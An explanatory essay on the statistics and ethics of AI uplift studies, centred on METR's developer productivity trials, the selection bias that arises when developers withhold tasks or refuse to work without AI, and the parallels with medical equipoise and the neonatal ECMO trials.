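# Measuring AI uplift when participants will not work without AI

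## Uplift studies and why they need a comparison group

An uplift study measures how much artificial intelligence (AI) changes what people can do, usually by comparing people or tasks with AI to people or tasks without it. Suppose a research group offers a software developer $50 an hour to work on her own projects, on the condition that a coin flip decides whether she may use AI on each task. She declines because she does not want to do half her work without AI.

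*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing share of developers did not want to take part in a study that required them to do some work without AI. The study was run by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Developers who decline for this reason lack what medical researchers call equipoise, which is uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. They may also be the kind of people whom AI helps most, in which case a study without them will produce too low an estimate of uplift.

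### What uplift means and who relies on it

Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by having or using AI, relative to a stated alternative. The comparison group works under that alternative, called the control condition, which might be no AI, internet search only, or an older AI model. Uplift can be negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it suggests improvement before anyone has measured anything. The paper also lists some conflicting uses. For instance, the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift to what bad actors could do with AI, while OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model.

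"Without AI" is also ambiguous. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the no-AI condition in METR's first developer trial ruled out all generative AI tools, including autocomplete built on language models, but allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI internally. An uplift figure means almost nothing unless the study specifies what the control condition allowed.

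AI developers use these figures in their safety frameworks, which are voluntary commitments that tie precautions to how dangerous a model proves to be. One test of danger is whether the model helps an amateur do something that used to take an expert. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares an unreleased model with ordinary internet access as aids for people who are not experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. Regulators have an interest too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on randomised controlled trials (RCTs), notes that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that state laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. However, most evaluations compare AI systems with each other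 and do not measure what a person can do with one.

Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up the people who build AI, because a large speed-up could lead to better AI that speeds them up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed this question. Employers want to know whether the tools are worth paying for. An employer who underestimates uplift misses some savings, but a safety team that underestimates it may release a model it should have held back.

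### One developer, one task

Suppose a developer has one bug to fix. Let Y(1) be the hours the fix takes her with AI, and Y(0) the hours without it. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The uplift on this task is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If Y(1) is 3 and Y(0) is 4, AI saves her an hour.

Nobody can observe both how long a person takes to fix a bug with AI and how long she would have taken without it. Once she has fixed the bug with AI, she knows the answer, so timing her again without AI would measure something else. The missing time is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened with the same person and task under the other condition. Researchers without a comparison group still need a value for it and often have to rely on someone's guess.

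Comparing the tasks she happened to do with AI to the tasks she did without it can give a badly wrong estimate of uplift, as four invented tasks illustrate.

| Task | Hours without AI, Y(0) | Hours with AI, Y(1) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Task 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Task 4 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | −2 |

AI saves the participant an average of two hours per task, but she uses it only on tasks 3 and 4, where it helps most. An observer compares her average time of 3.5 hours on the tasks with AI to 3 hours on the tasks without it, and concludes that AI slows her down by half an hour per task.

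The error has an exact form. Write E for an average, U = 1 for tasks on which she used AI and U = 0 for the rest, and read the upright bar as "among". Then:

E[Y | U = 1] − E[Y | U = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | U = 1] − E[Y(0) | U = 0] )

The left side is the difference the observer computes, +0.5 hours. On the right, the first term is the true effect of AI on the tasks where she used it, −3.5 hours. The term in round brackets is how much longer those tasks would have taken her than the others without AI, 7 hours against 3, or +4. This term is the selection effect, which arises because the tasks she used AI for differ systematically from the tasks she did without it. Selection can outweigh a large real effect, as it does here, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

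A coin flip does get rid of it, on average. There are six ways to pick two of these four tasks for AI. Depending on the pick, the comparison between the two pairs comes out anywhere from −4.5 to +0.5 hours, and the mean of all six is exactly −2. Any single draw can still be unlucky, which is why trials need many people or many tasks, and why researchers adjust for difficulty where they can. (In METR's first trial the tasks that landed in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. They took 34% longer than the others in the raw averages, and 19% longer after adjustment.)

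The quantity that random assignment recovers is the average effect:

Average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The second form is the useful one because it requires only two group averages, not both outcomes for the same task. The AI group's average estimates E[Y(1)], and the control group's average estimates E[Y(0)].

Researchers who measure task time often divide instead of subtracting. Becker and colleagues report the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. For the invented tasks that is 3/5 − 1, or 40% less time. Others invert the ratio and call the same result a speed-up of 1.67 times, so comparing two figures requires knowing which ratio each one uses.

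All of this assumes that people do as the coin flip tells them. Often they don't, and the name for that is noncompliance. Suppose the developer may use AI on task 3 but never gets round to opening it, and so takes the full 6 hours. Let Z = 1 mean that the coin flip allowed AI, and Z = 0 that it did not. The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as the coin flip made them, whatever people did afterwards:

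Intention-to-treat effect = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

If she does task 3 without AI even though it was allowed, the average with AI allowed is 3.75 hours, and the effect shrinks from −2 to −1.25 hours. Moving task 3 to the no-AI group would reintroduce selection bias, because it would sort tasks by her choice instead of by the coin flip, which was the only random part of the study. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main analysis.

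### Randomising people or randomising tasks

Most uplift studies randomly assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it. METR's developer trials instead randomized AI access for each task, so every developer worked both with and without AI.

Randomising tasks gives more precise estimates than randomising people. Programmers differ enormously in speed, and a trial that randomises people has to average out those differences, whereas a developer who works both with and without AI serves as her own comparison. However, she has to accept doing some of her work without AI, and she usually knows this when deciding which tasks to submit. What she learns from AI on one task may also help her on a later task where AI is not allowed.

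Randomising people instead of tasks reduces the problem of task choice, since a participant has less reason to hold back one task and offer another when the same rule covers all of them. But it makes refusal worse, because a developer who objects to giving up AI for half her tasks is unlikely to accept the risk of losing it for all of them. Becker and colleagues list more selection among developers and less statistical power as drawbacks of the switch. Participants who work together may also share tips or templates, so that those with AI help those without it, and researchers may have to randomise whole teams.

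The measured uplift depends on which tasks are chosen. A note on task substitution by METR (2026) gives an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (code changes submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old workload would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. Her new workload takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. The increase in the value of her work lies between these two figures, provided that she divides her time sensibly and judges correctly where AI helps.

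The gap widens as AI gets better at particular things. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour, the same method gives an uplift of 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one, and both figures are correct. In METR's trials, developers wrote down each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the list could not change partway through in response to AI. But the developers already knew what AI could do when they wrote their lists.

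### Access, use and newer models

People often run together three different questions about uplift, and a trial that answers one may say little about the others.

The effect of access is the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not people then use it. The intention-to-treat effect measures this directly. In METR's first trial, developers could decline to use AI on tasks that allowed it, and screen recordings showed no AI use in 16.4% of such cases. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department should look at the effect of access, because some staff will never log in.

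The effect of use is what AI does for people who work with it. Most people mean this effect when they ask whether AI makes programmers faster. It is harder to measure than the effect of access because use is not randomized, and people open the tool when they expect it to help. Estimating the effect of use from the effect of access requires further assumptions about who those people are and whether access could have affected them other than through use.

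Then there is the effect of a newer model over an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two Claude models from Anthropic, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which makes such a trial far easier to staff. But the total uplift from the new model splits into two steps:

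Y(new) − Y(0) = [ Y(new) − Y(old) ] + [ Y(old) − Y(0) ]

The pilot provides evidence about the uplift from the old model to the new one, but not about the uplift from no AI to the old model. The latter may be most of the total uplift, which is what matters to a safety team worried about what amateurs can do with AI at all.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the people and tasks, the AI access they were given, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. "AI makes developers 20% faster" omits or leaves vague most of these details.

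### How a trial loses its control group

Three kinds of validity matter most here. Internal validity is the degree to which AI, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the difference in their results. External validity is the degree to which the effect carries over to other people, tasks, settings and models. Construct validity is the degree to which what a study does and measures matches the concepts it is meant to represent. For example, it depends on whether hours logged reflect productivity and whether the "no AI" group actually works without AI.

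When participants do not want to work without AI, a trial can lose its control group at three points, and each loss harms the results in a different way.

Before enrolment, some people decline to join, and others hold back the tasks they don't want to do without AI. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison on the remaining tasks, so the trial is internally valid, but it has less external validity because the remaining people and tasks don't represent the ones the researchers wanted to study. If the developer in the invented example submits only tasks 1 and 2, even a flawless trial will show that AI saves her half an hour per task, when the true average across all her work is two hours per task.

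Once participants learn which condition they were assigned, some of those assigned to "no AI" give up before finishing, and the groups are no longer comparable. Suppose the developer submits all four tasks but abandons tasks 3 and 4 whenever they are assigned to "no AI". The finished tasks average 3 hours both with and without AI, so the comparison shows no uplift even though AI saves two hours per task.

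Finally, people in the control group may use AI without reporting it. This is called contamination, and a contaminated trial can still look sound, with every participant present and every task finished. If the developer uses AI on task 4, which she was supposed to do without it, her average time without AI drops from 5 hours to 4, which halves the measured effect.

All three losses push the estimate down in this example, because the developer knows where AI helps her and acts on it. Other losses could push it up. Some developers refuse a trial because they dislike AI and don't want to spend half their time with it, and losing them would raise the estimate if AI does little for them.

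## What happened when developers refused to work without AI

METR has run two trials that randomly assigned each of a developer's tasks to allow or forbid AI. It found enough willing developers for the first trial, in early 2025, and the result surprised nearly everyone who had tried to predict it. In the second, which began in August 2025, so many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that METR no longer considered its estimate reliable.

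### The first trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that could have tempted them to split their tasks into smaller ones or lower their standards.

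Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to break up any longer than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed came only after these forecasts. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers logged their active working time and typically recorded their screens.

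The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 2% to 39% longer. On a subset of tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own logs, so misreported hours don't explain it.

The developers' forecasts had implied the opposite, that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. That estimate was about 40 percentage points from the measured effect, and months of alternating between the two conditions had hardly changed the average belief. Outside experts were further off. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted average savings of 39% and 38%. None of the machine-learning experts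 predicted a slowdown.

The slowdown is surprising because developers did not have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A developer who noticed that AI was slowing her down could have stopped using it, so the effect should have been about zero at worst. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers overused AI because they overrated it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

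Becker and colleagues thought AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they did not conclude that it slows programmers in general. But the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured matters for other trials too, because developers use the same beliefs to decide which trials to join and which tasks to submit.

### From hours to a percentage

A simple comparison of average hours would have been very noisy, since one task may take ten times as long as another for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Becker and colleagues instead fitted an equation by linear regression, which picks the coefficients that bring its predictions closest to the data:

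log(T) = α + β·A + δ·log(F) + ε

T is the time the task took. A is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, α sets the baseline, and β is the effect of allowing AI. Since A records whether AI was allowed, not whether it was used, β is an intention-to-treat effect.

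Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β describes a percentage change rather than a fixed number of hours. If AI cuts the time for every task by 10%, it saves six minutes on a one-hour task and an hour on a ten-hour task, but both count as the same effect in the equation. The percentage change is e^β − 1. In the first trial β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, which gives the 19%. The ends of the confidence interval are 1.96 standard errors above and below β, converted in the same way. The conversion makes the interval slightly lopsided, with 17 percentage points below the estimate and 20 above.

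The equation includes the forecast to adjust for differences in difficulty. Developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well (on tasks without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59), so the equation can adjust for a task that took longer because it was harder. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence the forecasts.

### The second trial

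During 2025, agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own, spread among open-source developers. To find out what had changed, METR (2026) began a larger trial in August with the same basic design as the first. The trial has data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. This time METR paid developers $50 an hour.

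| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the raw figures are compatible with AI making no difference. The change from 19% more time to 18% less does not compare the same group, since the first figure covers sixteen people and the second covers only the ten who agreed to go without AI again. The difference between 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones is also less clear than it appears, because the interval for the new developers lies entirely inside the interval for the returning ones.

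METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless states that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The figures in the table aren't enough to support that conclusion on their own. METR also relied on conversations with participants and on an argument about the people and tasks missing from the trial. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

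### Where people and tasks went missing

Some developers declined to join the trial because they would not do half their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial answered the new invitation with "I'm torn", because they wanted to help but also liked AI too much. METR does not report how many developers refused, so the size of this loss is hard to judge.

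When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said that they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. The share of tasks held back could be smaller than the share of developers who held some back. If all developers had equally long task lists and 40% of them each held back a quarter of their tasks, the trial would lose only 10% of the tasks.

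Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one of them finished none of these tasks. There was little sign of this in the first trial, where developers committed to finishing every task. They failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. They also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, but Becker and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found no connection with the random assignment. Among developers who kept their commitment on every task, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall 19%.

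Even finished tasks could be hard to time. If a developer sets an agent to work on a bug for an hour, she might spend ten minutes instructing it and checking the result, and the other fifty on something unrelated. Logging the full hour would count fifty minutes of other work toward the bug and make AI look slow. Logging ten minutes would be more accurate, but it would leave out the time lost switching between tasks, and few people can accurately reconstruct a day of such switching. In an analysis of transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) found signs that running more agents at once may go with larger time savings. If so, time logs are least reliable for the developers who save the most time with AI.

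METR judged that the stalled tasks and unreliable hours did less damage than the refusals and withheld tasks. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR mentions this in passing, but it seems important because comparing hours doesn't capture the benefit when a developer takes the same two hours with AI but also delivers a set of tests.

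### How far missing tasks move the average

The bias from withheld tasks depends on how many are missing and how different they are. Let D be the share of time that AI saves on a task, and let S be 1 if the task enters the trial and 0 if the developer keeps it out. Write p for the share of tasks that enter. The true average over all tasks is a weighted average of the two kinds:

E[D] = p·E[D | S = 1] + (1 − p)·E[D | S = 0]

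A trial without other flaws estimates E[D | S = 1], the saving on the tasks that entered. Subtracting the true average from it gives the error:

E[D | S = 1] − E[D] = (1 − p) · ( E[D | S = 1] − E[D | S = 0] )

The trial's error equals the share of tasks excluded multiplied by the difference in average AI uplift between the included and excluded tasks. The error is zero if no tasks are excluded or if both groups have the same average uplift.

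Suppose developers enter 60% of tasks into the trial, on which AI saves 10%, and withhold the other 40%, on which AI would save 50%. The true average saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%, but the trial shows 10%. This 16-point shortfall matches the formula: 0.4 × (10 − 50) = −16 percentage points. Adding more developers who behave the same way would not reduce it.

This calculation treats all tasks as equally long. To measure the share of total working time that AI saves, p has to be a share of hours rather than tasks, and the bias can be much larger. METR takes some comfort from the fact that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but a few long tasks can make up much of the working time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% on each. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she withholds only the tenth,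 which makes up more than half of her hours, the trial shows a saving of 10%, when AI would save 19.8 of her 38 hours, or 52%.

The 20-hour task may not belong in the average at its full length, because she might never have taken it on without AI. This is task substitution again, so the true average depends on which tasks it covers.

### Dropping out before and after the coin flip

Whether a task drops out before or after random assignment matters a great deal. A developer might have equal numbers of two-hour and six-hour tasks, with AI saving exactly 20% of the time on each, but dislike doing the long ones by hand.

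| What she does | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Measured saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submits and finishes everything | 4.00 | 3.20 | 20% |
| Withholds half of the long tasks before the coin flip | 3.33 | 2.67 | 20% |
| Submits everything, then abandons half of the long tasks that must be done without AI | 3.33 | 3.20 | 4% |

When she withholds tasks beforehand, the comparison is still correct for the tasks she submitted. Here it is also correct for all her tasks, because AI saves the same share of time on each. The 10% in the earlier example was correct only for the tasks submitted.

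When she abandons tasks afterwards, the estimate is wrong even for the tasks she submitted. Let R(1) be 1 if she would finish a task when the coin flip allows AI, and R(0) be 1 if she would finish it when the flip rules AI out. With Y(1) and Y(0) as the hours with and without AI, as before, the comparison of finished tasks is:

E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R(1) = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1] )

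The first term on the right is the real effect on the tasks she finishes with AI, −0.8 hours. The term in round brackets is the difference in difficulty between the tasks she finishes with AI and those she finishes without it, 4 − 3.33 = +0.67 hours. They add up to −0.13 hours, which is the 4% in the table. Random assignment was supposed to make the bracketed term zero, but her choices after the coin flip made the two groups of finished tasks differ in difficulty.

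The forecasts in METR's equation can correct some of this. If she abandons tasks that she had forecast to be long, the regression adjusts for forecast length and compares the remaining short tasks with each other. This doesn't help when she abandons a task that turned out to be harder than she forecast, because the forecast doesn't reflect the extra difficulty. Eleven of the 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped in the first trial were of this sort. They didn't visibly distort the results because the developers seem to have dropped them regardless of the coin flip. The developer in the second trial who finished nothing without AI is a harder case, since the only no-AI times available for comparison came from other people.

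Researchers can partly control which of the two problems they get. If they require people to finish every task they submit, people will probably submit fewer. This tradeoff is often worthwhile, because a correct answer about a narrower set of tasks is easier to interpret than a wrong answer about a wider one. But the correct answer may be of little interest if the narrower set leaves out most of the work people use AI for.

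### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that its estimate is likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. In the selection formula, this means that AI saves more time on tasks outside the trial than on tasks inside it. Nobody timed the tasks outside, but METR knows that developers expected AI to help a lot with them. The argument therefore works only if AI saves more time on the tasks where developers expect it to. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it.

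That is a serious problem for the argument, though not a fatal one. The argument only requires developers to know which tasks AI helps with more, not how much it helps. Becker and colleagues checked whether they knew this by sorting the tasks in the first trial by the time saving that developers had forecast. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and AI did not slow developers down on the tasks with the highest forecasts, which were savings of about a third or more. Developers therefore ranked their tasks fairly well, even though they were badly wrong about the overall size of the effect.

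This check supports METR's claim about the direction of the bias but doesn't establish its size. On tasks where developers forecast savings of a third or more, AI didn't slow them down, but it saved them little time. If developers in the second trial were as overoptimistic, a task that someone held back in the hope of a 90% saving may have offered far less. The check also splits 246 tasks into three groups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind.

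The argument is weaker for developers who declined to take part at all. They submitted no forecasts or tasks, and they may have declined as much for comfort as for speed. One participant who held back tasks compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In the first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor afterwards, even though allowing AI had slowed them down on average. If developers refuse because working without AI has become tedious, AI might save them no more time than it saves anyone else, and the estimate would change little without them.

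One reply is that developers' beliefs deserved more trust in late 2025 than in early 2025, because the tools were better and developers had more experience. The first reason is fairly convincing, since a belief in large savings could be true of later models even if it was false of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second is less convincing. Only 44% of developers in the first trial had used Cursor before, whereas the 349 technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed the following year had used agentic coding tools for seven months on average. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. AI did speed up the one developer who had passed 50 hours, though a single case is weak evidence. More fundamentally, people who use AI every day get almost no feedback on how long the same work would have taken without it.

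The second trial's data allow a more direct check, since developers again made forecasts before each coin flip. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the public dataset in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a time saving of 6% across all developers and tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so higher forecasts again went with larger savings. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty around either figure.

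Under the selection formula, a difference of this size has little effect on the estimate. If developers had withheld half of all their tasks, and AI saved seven points more on those than on the tasks they submitted, the trial would understate the saving by 3.5 points, and the true figure would be about 10% rather than 6%. A much larger figure requires assuming that the missing developers are unusual as well. TFD supposed that half the relevant developers were missing and that AI saved them 25%, the largest estimate for any single developer. With a further allowance for withheld tasks, the overall saving came to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose high values and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

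Even so, the true figure could be higher than 20%. Both calculations use tasks that developers were willing to submit to estimate the effect on the missing ones, but developers withheld the task that takes 20 hours by hand because it was unlike those they submitted. Reanalyzing the submitted tasks cannot show how AI would have affected the others, although statistical bounds can limit the range of possible answers.

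"Lower bound" is also slightly too strong, because the argument addresses only bias. The estimate for returning developers is based on ten people, so it could be above the true saving by chance even if selection pulled it down. "Probably too low" would be more accurate. That description is well supported for withheld tasks and plausible for developers who declined, but it doesn't indicate whether the shortfall is three points or thirty.

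### What the pay cut may have done

METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the two trials. It thinks the cut contributed to the refusals and the withheld tasks, but that rising expectations of AI were the main cause. The data can't confirm this, because METR paid everyone within each trial the same rate and the tools got better over the same period. Lower pay and better tools would each make people less willing to work without AI.

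The pay cut might even account for the pattern that METR attributes to expectations, because low pay drives out the tasks with the highest uplift first. Suppose the developer whose task needs two hours with AI and 20 by hand values her time at w dollars an hour. If she keeps the task out of the trial, she does it with AI in two hours and earns nothing extra. If she submits it at a pay rate of r, she is equally likely to work two hours for 2r or 20 hours for 20r, and the the second outcome takes 18 hours that she could have spent on something else. On average she gains 11r and loses 9w, so submitting is worth it only if w is below about 1.22r. The cutoff is $183 when the trial pays $150 an hour and $61 when it pays $50. An experienced programmer could easily value her time between those cutoffs, and she would then submit the task at $150 an hour but not at $50.

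Another task might take two hours by hand and 1.8 with AI. By the same reasoning, she gains 1.9r on average and loses 0.1w by submitting it, so she will submit it at either rate unless her time is worth more than 19 times the pay. Cutting the rate would therefore remove the tasks where AI saves the most time and keep the others in the study, even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

If METR had randomized each developer's pay rate, it could have measured how much higher pay would reduce refusals to work without AI. It has since listed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, among its options. It has also tried to avoid the problem with a fixed-task pilot that compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI.

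## When withholding a treatment counts as a harm

Doctors had trouble filling control groups long before METR did. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) describes a breast cancer trial that foundered largely because the doctors running it already preferred one treatment and so enrolled too few patients. A doctor who thinks one treatment is better seems to wrong her patient if she lets him be randomly assigned the other. If the same is true of AI, researchers shouldn't ask people to join a no-AI group, even if they could find volunteers.

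### Whose uncertainty counts

The usual answer in medicine is that a trial wrongs nobody as long as it is uncertain which treatment is better. The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced this idea, called equipoise, into research ethics in 1974. As *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarises his rule, a doctor may offer a patient a place in a randomised trial only when she herself is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better.

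Freedman thought that hardly any trial could meet this demand. Researchers test a new treatment because they have some reason to think it works, so many favour one treatment before the first patient enrols. As results come in, the first pair of patients provides as much evidence as the last, so a doctor who feels uneasy about randomising when the result is almost significant should have felt uneasy after the first pair. Freedman didn't think hiding the interim results from her would help, because she has a duty to find out whatever is relevant to her patient's care.

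Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which is uncertainty in the expert community as a whole. A trial may start if experts disagree about the treatments, or soon will, and its result could settle the dispute. Doctors with a strong preference may take part if they accept that colleagues they respect prefer the other treatment. They may have to tell patients about their preference, and a patient who trusts her own doctor over the profession can decline to join. Her refusal doesn't make the trial unethical.

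Freedman gives no moral weight to a preference unless it rests on public evidence that would convince the community. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues polled for METR's first trial expected AI, on average, to save a lot of time, but a forecast in a survey is closer to a hunch than to that kind of evidence. If clinical equipoise depended only on how many experts favored each side, there would have been little of it, and METR should not have run the trial, which found that AI slowed people down.

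Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, want to drop equipoise as a basis for research ethics. They argue that it conflates the principle that researchers should not already know the answer to their question with the principle that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. They accept the first principle but deny that the second follows from it. For example, a trial might compare a new antidepressant with a placebo. Nobody knows whether the new drug beats the placebo, so the trial satisfies the first principle, but the placebo group goes without older drugs that work.

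Miller and Brody also point out that researchers do biopsies and lumbar punctures purely to measure something. No doctor could justify these as care, but people generally accept them in research if the risk is modest. In Miller and Brody's view, a researcher therefore doesn't have the same duties to a participant as a doctor has to a patient. The researcher must avoid exploiting participants, which means getting their consent, running a study that can answer a worthwhile question, and keeping the risks reasonable.

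In a reply that Miller and Brody quote, Freedman and two co-authors argued that even someone who goes to a clinic about a minor condition, such as an allergy, has shown that the symptoms trouble her enough to want treatment. Likewise, a developer who uses AI every day has shown that she thinks it worth having. That is a good reason to ask her permission and pay her, but hardly a reason to stop her from agreeing to take part. Miller and Brody's account also fits AI trials better in general, since Freedman's rule is based on what doctors owe their patients. METR owes developers honesty and fair treatment, but it has no duty to give them the best coding tool.

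The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the main international code for medical research, takes a position between the two. It requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also do so for compelling methodological reasons, but only if the people who go without the best proven treatment face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The National Academies' *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017) quotes these exceptions from the 2013 version, and the 2024 revision kept them in substance. The declaration doesn't bind a trial of programmers, since it governs medical research, but it is still useful to ask whether going without AI would add to their risk of serious or irreversible harm.

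### The heart-lung machine for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a heart-lung machine that can keep a newborn alive while its lungs recover. By 1985 several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of babies survived on it, and doctors believed that 20% or fewer of such babies would have survived without it. None of these reports included babies treated conventionally over the same period.

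Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues at the University of Michigan felt bound to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold the machine from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985) describes their compromise, an adaptive design called randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, a statistician draws a ball to pick the treatment and puts it back. If the baby survives, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, a ball for the other treatment. Random assignment ends once ten balls have been added for either treatment.

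The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the next baby's odds of being assigned ECMO to 3 to 1. Every baby after that got ECMO and lived, so the trial ended with eleven survivors on ECMO and only one baby in the control group.

This result was unsurprising. Suppose ECMO saved every baby and conventional treatment saved none. Every outcome would add an ECMO ball, so baby number n would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of entering the control group. Over ten babies, the expected size of the control group is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about two. The better the new treatment is, the less we can learn about the old one from such a trial. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind.

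Critics noted that the only control baby had been the sickest in the study. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports a second attempt at two Harvard hospitals. Doctors there assigned babies at random until four babies in one group had died, then gave every later baby the other treatment. They asked parents for consent only when a baby had been assigned to ECMO, so the parents of control babies were not told about the study. Ware acknowledges that this raises difficult questions. The larger *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) stopped recruiting early because babies given ECMO were clearly doing better.

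| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Harvard, random assignment | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Harvard, after random assignment ended | no babies | 1 of 20 |
| UK | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The statistician Donald Berry, in a comment published with Ware's paper, argued that the evidence for ECMO was already ample in 1985 and that the Harvard trial was therefore unethical. He was right that ECMO saves lives, but the older evidence was a poor guide to how many. At the Harvard hospitals, 11 of 13 comparable babies (85%) had died in 1982 and 1983, and Ware concedes that his team had searched the records for a group with high mortality. Once the trial began, only 40% of the babies given conventional treatment died. Comparing the 29 ECMO babies with the old records would have shown a benefit of about 81 percentage points.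 The benefit was 40 points among the Harvard babies assigned at random, and 26 points in the UK trial, which had a different mix of babies.

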